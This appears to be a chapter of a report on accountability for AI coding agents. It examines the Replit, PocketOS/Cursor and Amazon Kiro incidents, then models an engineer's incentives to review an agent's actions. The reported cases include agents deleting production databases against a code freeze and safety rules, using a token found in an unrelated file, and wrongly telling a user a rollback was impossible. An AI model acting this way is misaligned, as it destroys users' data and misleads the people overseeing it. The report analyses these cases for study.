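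On September 1, 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI code reviewer approve changes. The setting is off by default.

### From documents to practice

Together, the two studies cover contractual responsibility and the records available to support it. Neither observed anyone at work, so neither shows whether engineers grant less autonomy once they understand the terms. Treude lists this as an open question. Disclaimers might make developers more conservative, or the promise that they own the output might give them a false sense of security.

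The terms also settle only whether the vendor or the customer, usually a company, is responsible. If it is the customer, the company decides whether that means the engineer, the engineer's manager or nobody in particular.

Claims that a vendor's documentation omits something also need care. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that a particular tool did not document a particular control or record, and later readers refuted five of them. The finding about verification records was not one of the eight. Several full readings support it, but Farrag and Saber suggest weighing it against that failure rate.

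Some evidence from real repositories supports this. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who drew on 9,799 agent-written, human-reviewed pull requests and inspected 717 by hand. Among the merged ones, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Reviewers can read a diff closely without commenting, so these figures don't measure how much of the code they read.

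### Replit and Jason Lemkin's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also provides the database and hosting. SaaStr's account describes nine days and more than 100 hours of work. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

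During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries and ran destructive commands against the live data. It deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin posted on July 18 that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY.

The freeze and the directive were only text that the agent was supposed to follow. Its permissions still let it change live customer data, because at the time a Replit app used one database for both testing and live customers. In its account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that the team never imagined the two were the same database. It adds that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

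Lemkin's first public reaction was to ask how anyone could use the product in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". In a July 20 post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to TechTarget, he also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which would help explain its wrong answer about the rollback. The user had some means of finding the right answer, since a description of the rollback feature quoted by The Stack said it covered "any database changes".

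Replit then changed what the agent could do. It began separating test databases from live ones that same weekend and announced a mode that let users plan with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. It can view a read-only copy of the live data. Its changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app and approves them, a check that replaces an instruction the agent could disregard.

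Replit's terms did not reflect its apology. The version Treude read is dated August 8, 2025, three weeks after Lemkin's posts. It disclaims responsibility for accuracy and requires users to cover Replit's losses. A vendor can accept blame in public to keep its customers while its terms still leave them liable.

Lemkin drew a fairly narrow lesson about working with the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that "the same things would have happened" with more experience, except that Lemkin would have challenged the agent's report about the lost data. Within days of the deletion, Lemkin was also warning users to be completely sure what data an agent can touch, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr's account recommends agents for prototypes and less critical applications, and more traditional methods for systems a business depends on. These statements show greater caution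 after an incident, but they do not show how much autonomy Lemkin went on to grant or whether blame played a part.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

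The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also let its holder delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

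Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane described the incident as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, but the agent did not follow them. Railway had allowed a token meant for a minor chore to delete a production database. Crane put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility and said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. In the post, Crane assigned none of the fault to PocketOS, although the company had stored the token where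 the agent could find it. Crane argued that nobody would have kept it there if Railway had made clear what the token could do.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's version of the incident, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest access Railway offers and that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project. Abdelwahab also notes that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other.

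Railway recovered the data, so PocketOS did not have to rely permanently on the three-month-old copy or Crane's reconstructions. According to Abdelwahab, the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway also keeps separate backups at other sites, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

Railway's main change was to let programs that delete a volume through the API undo the deletion within 48 hours, as people using its website already could. It also promised to make the choice of token clearer. The delay can also confuse users. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon repeatedly sent the delete command and reported a bug because the volumes stayed visible. Railway then explained the waiting period.

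Railway had known about the gap. Another customer lost a volume through the same command on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and quoted the documentation, which warned of this. Railway applied the documented rule to the first customer but changed it after the second loss. It may have done so because Crane's post had drawn wide attention by then, though the involvement of an agent may also have mattered.

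Many people who read about the case blamed the founder. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* emphasized that PocketOS had used the agent "against live infrastructure" instead of keeping it in a test environment, whereas Crane wrote that the task was in staging. On a FreeBSD users' forum, replies in a thread that borrowed Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, included "Who gives an AI agent enough control to delete vital data and all backups?" and "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes." Others blamed the hosting company for making deletion so easy, though one of them admitted not knowing the details. A single thread is weak evidence of how opinion divided overall.

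The "confession" in the title was a message the agent wrote at Crane's request, listing the rules it had broken. Crane treated it as evidence against Cursor, "the agent on the record, in writing". A forum member objected that a language model cannot confess to anything. The objection has some force, because the message is text the agent generated afterwards, not a log of why it acted. Replit's agent had written an equally confident but incorrect message about the rollback.

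No one reported that a person approved the destructive command in either incident. Critics faulted the founders for what they had left accessible to the agent, which a user would address by restricting tokens and databases, not by reading diffs more closely. Both founders also ran their own companies, whereas an employee who had left the same token in the same file would have had to explain it to a manager as well as to critics online.

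## Amazon's agent-related outages and the dispute over their cause

Amazon built the coding agent in this case, sells it to customers, and employs the engineers who were using it when a service went down. The company publicly attributed the outage to "user error", and the user was an Amazon employee. No court or outside investigator has examined the outage. The public record consists of two Amazon blog posts, remarks by its spokespeople, and reports by journalists who interviewed anonymous employees or saw internal documents.

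### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The first incident interrupted Cost Explorer in mainland China for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, use this tool to track their spending on AWS. The Financial Times first reported the incident on February 19, 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make certain changes, and Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a reasonable way to fix a broken test system, but in production it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

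The newspaper reported that the agent could do this because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. It said the engineers also did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it. "The engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention," a senior AWS employee told the newspaper, calling such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

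Amazon replied the next day in a blog post, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the fault was a "misconfigured role" (a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It called the event extremely limited and said that no customer had inquired about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company had already told the Financial Times that it was "user error, not AI error". It had added that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that AI tools' involvement was a "coincidence".

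The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, since in both an engineer was using Kiro with more access than the task should have had. They differ mainly over the deletion. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied it. Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) describes it as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, the AWS service that sets up infrastructure from templates, but gives no source for this.

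Neither side has explained what happened to the permission prompt. If Kiro asks before acting by default, then either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured the agent to proceed without asking. The senior employee's remark suggests auto-approval. An AWS spokesperson told The Decoder that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take", which is true of the product, but did not say how this engineer had configured it. Reading and approving a request to delete a production environment is a different mistake from having turned off such requests weeks earlier.

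### The disputed second incident

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about another disruption involving an AI tool in the same months. Few details are available, and summaries of the report disagree about which tool was involved. The Decoder names Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant, while Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* names Kiro.

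Amazon changed its wording over about a day. It first told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its blog post, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire covered the post, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

These statements can all be true. Something went wrong in a part of Amazon other than AWS, and the blog post denied only that it was an AWS event. Someone who read only the post could easily have concluded that nothing had happened. However, the senior AWS employee had spoken of "at least two production outages", and the spokesperson's statement to The Decoder said the new safeguards followed "these events", though the plural may be loose wording. The second incident has no date, named service or account of what the tool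 did, so it supports very little beyond the claim that the December incident was not unique.

### The push to use Kiro

Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025. In a memo that November, about a month before the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon steered employees toward the tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell, who ran the technology behind the retail business, signed the memo. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, and Gizmodo reports that many engineers would have preferred outside tools such as Claude Code.

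Other employees described pressure to use AI. A software engineer quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* was getting messages about using AI from "all the way up the chain" and had heard that the team should do twice as much work because of it. More than half a dozen current and former corporate employees told the Guardian, in a report excerpted in beSpacific's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, that the company was pressing them to use AI throughout their work and tracking whether they did. They asked for anonymity because they feared professional repercussions for talking to a newspaper, which doesn't show that they expected blame for an agent's mistakes.

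An engineer could meet a usage goal without letting an agent act freely in production, for example by asking Kiro for suggestions once a week or having it write code that waits for review. But when a company measures use and not supervision, supervision becomes easier to neglect. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, holds the engineer responsible for the December outage and compares the agent to a text editor, which nobody would blame for a bad deletion. He then qualifies this, because agents can do damage that developers don't expect until they have seen it, and because companies like Amazon reward heavy use, which "naturally leads to overuse". The qualification is stronger than the comparison, because an agent, unlike a text editor, can choose what to delete.

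Amazon's blog post mentions a misconfigured role but not the adoption goal, so following company policy did not serve as a public excuse in this case.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website and app failed repeatedly in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Treadwell emailed staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" and asked them to attend a weekly operations meeting that was normally optional.

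The dispute this time was largely about a briefing note for that meeting. In the passages Orosz quotes from the Financial Times, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also named new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Treadwell, who had co-signed the memo promoting Kiro four months earlier, was reportedly telling engineers that the company had not fully worked out how to use such tools safely.

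Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Roytburg cites the Financial Times for this, which had seen both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites CNBC. No report explains who deleted the reference or why. Whoever deleted it may have wanted to protect Amazon's AI program, or may have found that the first draft was wrong.

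According to the Financial Times, the note also contained a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

Amazon published its second rebuttal on March 11. It said that the outages were unrelated to one another, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review.

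Amazon's phrase "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account, in which an engineer acted on wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old wiki page. Amazon may mean that an engineer who read the page directly would have made the same mistake. That is possible, but the page may not have stated the advice the tool inferred from it, and an engineer reading the page might have noticed how old it was. If the engineer accepted the advice without checking it, this was automation bias, to which both the tool's error and the engineer's trust in the tool contributed.

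The incident also differs from December in how much autonomy the AI had. Amazon described the AI as giving only decision support, which is level 2 on the five-level scale. Requiring a person's approval could not have helped, because a person was already making the decision. A second person who knew the system, or an up-to-date wiki, might have helped. Amazon reported that it had updated its internal guidance.

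Further controls came to light around the same time, when NDTV reported a 90-day "code safety reset", citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider. The reset covered 335 Tier-1 systems, the ones that directly affect shoppers, and required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. The measures were meant to add "controlled friction" while the company built more lasting safeguards, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

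The reset may explain how Amazon could deny a new approval rule while newspapers were reading about one in its documents. The two-review rule, as NDTV describes it, depends on which system a change touches, not on whether AI helped write it. A company with such a rule could truthfully say it had introduced no new requirement for "engineers working with AI tools". That doesn't account for the reported senior sign-off, which did single out AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed the sign-off without Amazon adopting it, or the newspaper may have misread the note, and the public documents don't settle the question.

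### Three descriptions of one deletion

"User error", "access control" and "agent decision" can all describe the same event, though much of the argument about the December outage treats them as competing answers. If the employees' account is right, the Cost Explorer outage required an engineer who gave Kiro the job and did not check its plan, a role that allowed deletion of a production environment, and an agent that chose to delete it.

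| Description | What went wrong | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| User error | The engineer set up or supervised the agent carelessly. | Train the engineer, write a clearer rule, or impose a penalty. |
| Access control | One person's role, and any tool using it, could delete a live system. | Narrow the role, or require a second person before anyone gets production access. |
| Agent decision | Kiro chose a destructive fix when a smaller one might have worked. | Block destructive actions, require approval for each one, or make the agent try its plan on a copy first. |

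How Amazon explains the outage affects the agent's autonomy because each explanation requires different people to make changes. If Amazon blames user error, the agent keeps all its permissions and the engineer has to be more careful, or becomes more afraid. If it blames access controls, it limits what the agent can reach, whatever the engineer does. If it blames the agent's decision, it restricts particular actions, and the team that builds Kiro also has something to fix.

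Amazon's phrase "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" treats the misconfiguration as the user's mistake, but the blog post doesn't identify who misconfigured the role. If the engineer running Kiro had set it up, "user error" is a fair label. If an administrator had set it up months before, and the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" as a result, the configuration error was the administrator's. The label would then put the engineer in something like a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for somebody else's mistake, though the engineer would still have let the agent work unchecked.

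Amazon's best argument for leaving the agent out of the explanation is that anyone with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. The role did allow this, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have been as likely to do it. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the same error but didn't. An overly broad permission can sit unused for years if everyone who holds it knows better than to delete a live service, and it becomes dangerous when a tool that behaves differently starts to use it. Data could show whether Kiro makes such errors more often than engineers do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it has published no figures. A useful comparison would be failures per thousand production changes with and without an agent, for work of similar difficulty.

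Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame its AI tools. GeekWire noted that the company sells these tools to AWS customers, which makes reports of AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs and a frequent critic of the company, accuses it of spending more energy on "defending AI's reputation than defending its engineers'". He says AWS is good at taking responsibility for its failures and normally responds to outages with a terse status entry and perhaps a technical summary. He could not recall an earlier blog post in which the company demanded that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage.

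His evidence is about public relations, and it doesn't establish that the explanation is false. Amazon doesn't always blame employees to protect its software. According to Engadget, the company attributed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took down services including Snapchat and Venmo, to a bug in its automation software. However, that bug was not in a product Amazon was trying to sell to programmers.

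### Whether the new controls contradict the official cause

After December, AWS introduced what it called numerous safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder argued that this "sits uneasily" with the claim that the problems were simply user error. One person's mistake would not obviously require new rules for everyone.

The objection works if "user error" means only that the engineer was careless and the system was fine, since training would then have been enough. It doesn't work against Amazon's fuller explanation, which was misconfigured access. Peer review is a sensible response to a role that lets one person do too much, whether or not an AI was involved. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that, "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review.

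Peer review would be an equally good response to an agent that makes destructive choices, since a second person might notice the agent's plan or refuse it access. Observers therefore can't infer from this safeguard which cause Amazon privately believed in.

A rule that applied only to AI-assisted work would reveal more about what Amazon believed, because a company that thinks AI's involvement was a coincidence has no reason to require extra approval for AI-assisted changes in particular. The reported senior sign-off was such a rule, so whether it existed matters more than the details of an internal procedure usually would. If it did exist, at least one senior executive considered AI assistance a risk in its own right, whatever the blog posts said. Amazon says it never introduced such a rule, and if that is right, its controls are consistent with its claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

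Amazon has not said publicly whether "peer review for production access" means that a colleague approves each change or only the engineer's access, and how much the review limits agents depends on which it is. If a colleague approves each change, someone sees a plan to delete an environment before it runs. If the approval instead covers an engineer's access for an afternoon, Kiro could then do anything the role allows, and the review would mainly add another name to the record. Quinn also doubts that enough reviewers will be available, because Amazon has been laying off thousands of the people who would have to do the work.

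### What engineers did afterwards

No public evidence shows how Amazon treated the engineers involved. The company has neither announced discipline nor ruled it out, and the employees who spoke to reporters did not say what happened to their colleagues. In its blog posts, Amazon attributed fault to users but did not name anyone. The first post pointed to the company's Correction of Error process, which teams have used to review incidents for more than two decades. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had posted a postmortem of the December outage internally. That document might show whether the reviewers faulted a person, but it is not public.

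There is equally little evidence on whether colleagues then gave agents less autonomy. A week after the March meeting, an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is the opposite of what one would expect if the outages had made everyone cautious, but it is one person's impression and doesn't compare the months before and after.

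The same article describes Alexey Grigorev, a solo developer who was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live system, including years of course data. AWS support helped restore it. Grigorev wrote publicly that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish, and he urged others to build in safeguards. He could write this without a manager reading it, while the Amazon engineers have given no such account.

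Amazon as a whole kept delegating work to AI agents. In June 2026, AWS head Matt Garman said in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that most of the company's engineers no longer write code by hand. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026), Amazon then released a system that lets Kiro agents investigate incidents and carry out migrations "without active supervision". In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) described a product written entirely by thousands of autonomous agents. Other teams had trouble overseeing spending. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a failed coding project using Claude cost the company $1.8 million, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months.

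*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), which comes from Kiro's own developers, offers the closest look at delegation in production. It describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and in under fourteen minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information, so it can investigate freely but can change very little. An agent with that access could not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment, even if it had reasoned badly and the engineer had checked nothing.

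An access-control explanation suggests this remedy, and engineers could adopt it even if they did not fear blame. Somarouthu's team chose it for one kind of work, and reading logs is safer than changing systems regardless of who gets punished.

By November 2026 Amazon had also changed what it expects of its software engineers. The new guidelines give more weight to what customers get from the work than to heavy use of AI, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). This could weaken one incentive to delegate to agents, because engineers who made risky changes by hand would no longer seem to be falling behind. The revision came eight months after the retail outages, but the timing alone doesn't show that the outages prompted it.

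## How expected blame enters an engineer's choice

Nothing public shows whether Amazon's engineers gave Kiro less autonomy after the outages, but their incentives are easier to work out. An engineer deciding whether to check an agent's action weighs the effort of checking against the blame that may follow if the action does damage. The company weighs the same effort against its own losses. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate when the two calculations lead to different decisions.

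### A model of one approval

Suppose the shop's agent asks permission to run a command. The engineer can check what the command will do before approving it, or turn on auto-approval and let it run.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of reviewing one action | $1, or a minute at $60 an hour |
| p | Chance that the action is harmful | 0.001 |
| d | Share of harmful actions that review catches | varies |
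| L | Company's loss from a harmful action | $10,000 |
| K | Engineer's loss from full blame, such as a missed bonus | $2,000 |
| a | Share of full blame if the action ran unapproved | varies |
| r | Share of full blame if the engineer approved it | varies |

Without review, the engineer's expected cost is paK. With review, the engineer pays c every time and still takes some blame for the harmful actions that slip through, which adds p(1 − d)rK. Dropping review is therefore better for the engineer when

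c > pK[a − (1 − d)r].

The company pays the same c for the engineer's time, and review saves it a share d of its expected loss. It gains from dropping review when

c > pdL.

The right-hand side of each formula is a threshold, the most that a review can cost and still be worth doing.

Suppose first that review catches 30% of harmful actions, and that the engineer takes full blame for a harmful action whether or not they approved it (d = 0.3, a = r = 1). The engineer's threshold is $0.60 and the company's is $3. At $1 a review, the engineer turns on auto-approval and gains 40 cents per action, while the company loses $2. The engineer drops a useful review because full blame costs them only a fifth of what the harm costs the company.

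Now suppose the agent's requests are so terse that review catches only 2% of harmful actions, and that managers are lenient with anyone who followed the approval procedure (d = 0.02, a = 1, r = 0.2). The engineer's threshold rises to $1.61 and the company's falls to $0.20. The engineer keeps reviewing, although the company would be 80 cents better off per action without review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in the loop but lacks the practical means to judge.

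A manager angry about an outage might raise the penalty K from $2,000 to $5,000. The engineer who takes equal blame either way would then have a threshold of $1.50 and start reviewing, as the company would want. But the engineer with the terse requests would have a threshold of $4.02 and keep a nearly useless review even if it took four minutes.

Rearranging the engineer's threshold shows why the same penalty has such different effects:

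pK[(a − r) + dr].

The term dr is the blame an engineer avoids by catching harmful actions. The term a − r is the blame they avoid by having approved, whether or not the review catches anything. With the terse requests, less than one cent of the $1.61 comes from catching harm, and the rest comes from having approved.

Approval can also increase an engineer's blame, since it puts their name on the action. If the engineer gets half of full blame for an unapproved action and all of it for an approved one (d = 0.3, a = 0.5, r = 1), the threshold is below zero. The engineer would then prefer not to review even if it took no effort, and a harsher penalty strengthens that preference.

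| | Equal blame either way | Approval gives cover | Approval exposes the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm caught (d) | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Blame if unapproved (a) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blame if approved (r) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Engineer's threshold, K = $2,000 | $0.60 | $1.61 | −$0.40 |
| Engineer's threshold, K = $5,000 | $1.50 | $4.02 | −$1.00 |
| Company's threshold | $3.00 | $0.20 | $3.00 |

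Whether fear of blame makes engineers grant agents more or less autonomy depends on both the size of the penalty and the difference in blame between approved and unapproved actions. A manager who punishes people after an outage may never have thought about that difference.

### Approving without reading

So far the engineer either reviews properly or not at all. In practice they can also click approve without reading, which takes almost no effort and catches nothing. If managers can't tell this from a real review, the engineer gets the same share of blame, r, either way. Reading is then worth the effort only when c is below pdrK.

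Leniency toward engineers who approve an agent's actions can weaken review. Suppose reading before approving catches 30% of harmful actions, and approval cuts the engineer's blame to a fifth. Clicking approve without reading is then better for the engineer than auto-approval, because it reduces blame. But reading is better than clicking only if it costs less than 12 cents, so the company gets almost no checking from its approval step.

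*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) reaches a related result with a formal model. In the model, an analyst's report passes through reviewers who can't see how hard the analyst worked. A bonus for a particular review record encourages effort only to the extent that effort makes that record more likely. If reviewers approve everything without checking, careful and careless analysts end up with the same record, and a bonus for agreement gives neither a reason to work harder. An approval log has the same weakness if it shows only that someone clicked. Farrag and Saber found no documented record of what a reviewer had checked.

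Blame can depend on how much care someone took, if the people judging can see evidence of it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 mock jurors, who read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI tool had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions. The study concerns legal liability in an invented case, but it suggests that engineers would have more reason to review an agent's work if the record showed that they had done so.

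### What the model leaves out

Engineers also take blame for being slow, which in effect raises c. If each review costs another 70 cents in lost standing with a manager who counts finished tasks, even the engineer with a threshold of $1.61 stops reviewing.

Pressure to use agents probably lowers a, because the engineer can point to the policy. In the equal-blame example, lowering a from 1 to 0.8 cuts the engineer's threshold from $0.60 to $0.20. Amazon's adoption goal could have had this effect inside the company.

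Pride in craft has the opposite effect. Some engineers would be ashamed to ship something they hadn't read, even if nobody found out, so they value review regardless of K. Handing the work to a machine may weaken that feeling. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to a machine, and over 80% cheated when they could simply set it a goal. The experiments did not measure responses to blame.

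The model's largest simplification may be its assumption that the engineer knows all the numbers. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an engineer can approve hundreds without seeing a harmful one, and may come to treat p as zero. They also have to guess a and r, perhaps from what happened to one colleague two years ago. Surveys of developers are a better guide than the model to how much each influence matters.

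### Whether delegating shifts blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether a person who lets someone else decide is blamed less than one who makes the decision, which the model can't show. They ran the experiment with students in Zurich, using real money.

The students played in groups of four. One player, the decider, could split 20 points equally, or keep nine, give nine to a second player and leave one each for the other two. The decider could also hand the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom the players held responsible.

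Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose that split, deciders lost only 1.31 points on average and the second player lost 3.96. Deciders responded to this difference, with 56% delegating when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Under the threat of punishment, delegating also earned them more on average than choosing either split themselves would have.

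Deciders delegated more as they gained experience. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The punishers did not become harder on delegators over time.

A coding agent differs from the second player because nobody can cut its pay. In another version, the decider could delegate only to a computerized die, which landed on the unfair split 40% of the time. The students punished deciders about a third less when the die produced the unfair split than when deciders chose it themselves (2.98 points compared with 4.64). However, Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility, which assigns none to chance, had implied that the decider would be fully responsible in both cases.

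If engineers' managers were as lenient, a would be about 0.64 when r is 1. If review caught 30% of harmful actions, the engineer's threshold would then be slightly below zero, so auto-approval would be safer for them. The comparison is loose, though, because many deciders wanted the unfair split and profited from it, while an engineer who turns on auto-approval gains a little time and doesn't want the agent to delete a database. Managers may also see auto-approval as carelessness, which has no counterpart in the game.

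*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested a situation closer to an ordinary mistake at work. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or lower the payment of the person who had made this choice for them by up to €4.

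After a bad outcome, participants gave an average of 12.96 units to people who had delegated to the algorithm and 8.53 to people who had relied on their own work. Delegating to another person made no significant difference (8.26 against 7.29). Delegating to a machine therefore reduced the penalty for failure, while good outcomes earned about the same reward whether or not people had delegated.

The result is fragile because the difference, worth about 44 cents, only just reached statistical significance. Feier and colleagues also tested the algorithm and human groups separately, which doesn't establish that the effect was larger for the algorithm. By contrast, participants in a later experiment, reported in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed advice from an AI rather than a person, but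 punished them no differently.

Feier and colleagues' participants also did not take advantage of the leniency. In the algorithm group, 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% in the human group, a difference that could be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. They had not seen how others would judge them, whereas the Zurich students who played ten rounds saw the results after each one. Engineers may likewise need to see what happens to colleagues before blame affects what they delegate.

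### Agreeing with a machine or overruling it

An engineer who approves an agent's proposal still makes the decision, somewhat like a judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation. Some legal scholars worry that judges will follow these recommendations to avoid blame, because if a judge releases someone despite a high risk score and that person commits another crime, the score is on record.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) found little sign that an algorithm's advice protects a decision-maker from blame. Across two American samples, 2,765 people read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation, or overruled its recommendation of prison. Respondents blamed the judge about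 9% more for agreeing with the algorithm and about 6% more for overruling it than for deciding alone. The two effects were small and did not differ significantly from each other, and neither was significant in a follow-up with 1,423 people.

In the follow-up, some respondents thought the judge who agreed should have relied more on their own judgment, and those respondents assigned more blame. This may explain why agreement did not protect the judge, though the researchers advise caution about this analysis. A manager could likewise tell an engineer who defends an approval by pointing to the agent's confident summary that they should have used their own judgment.

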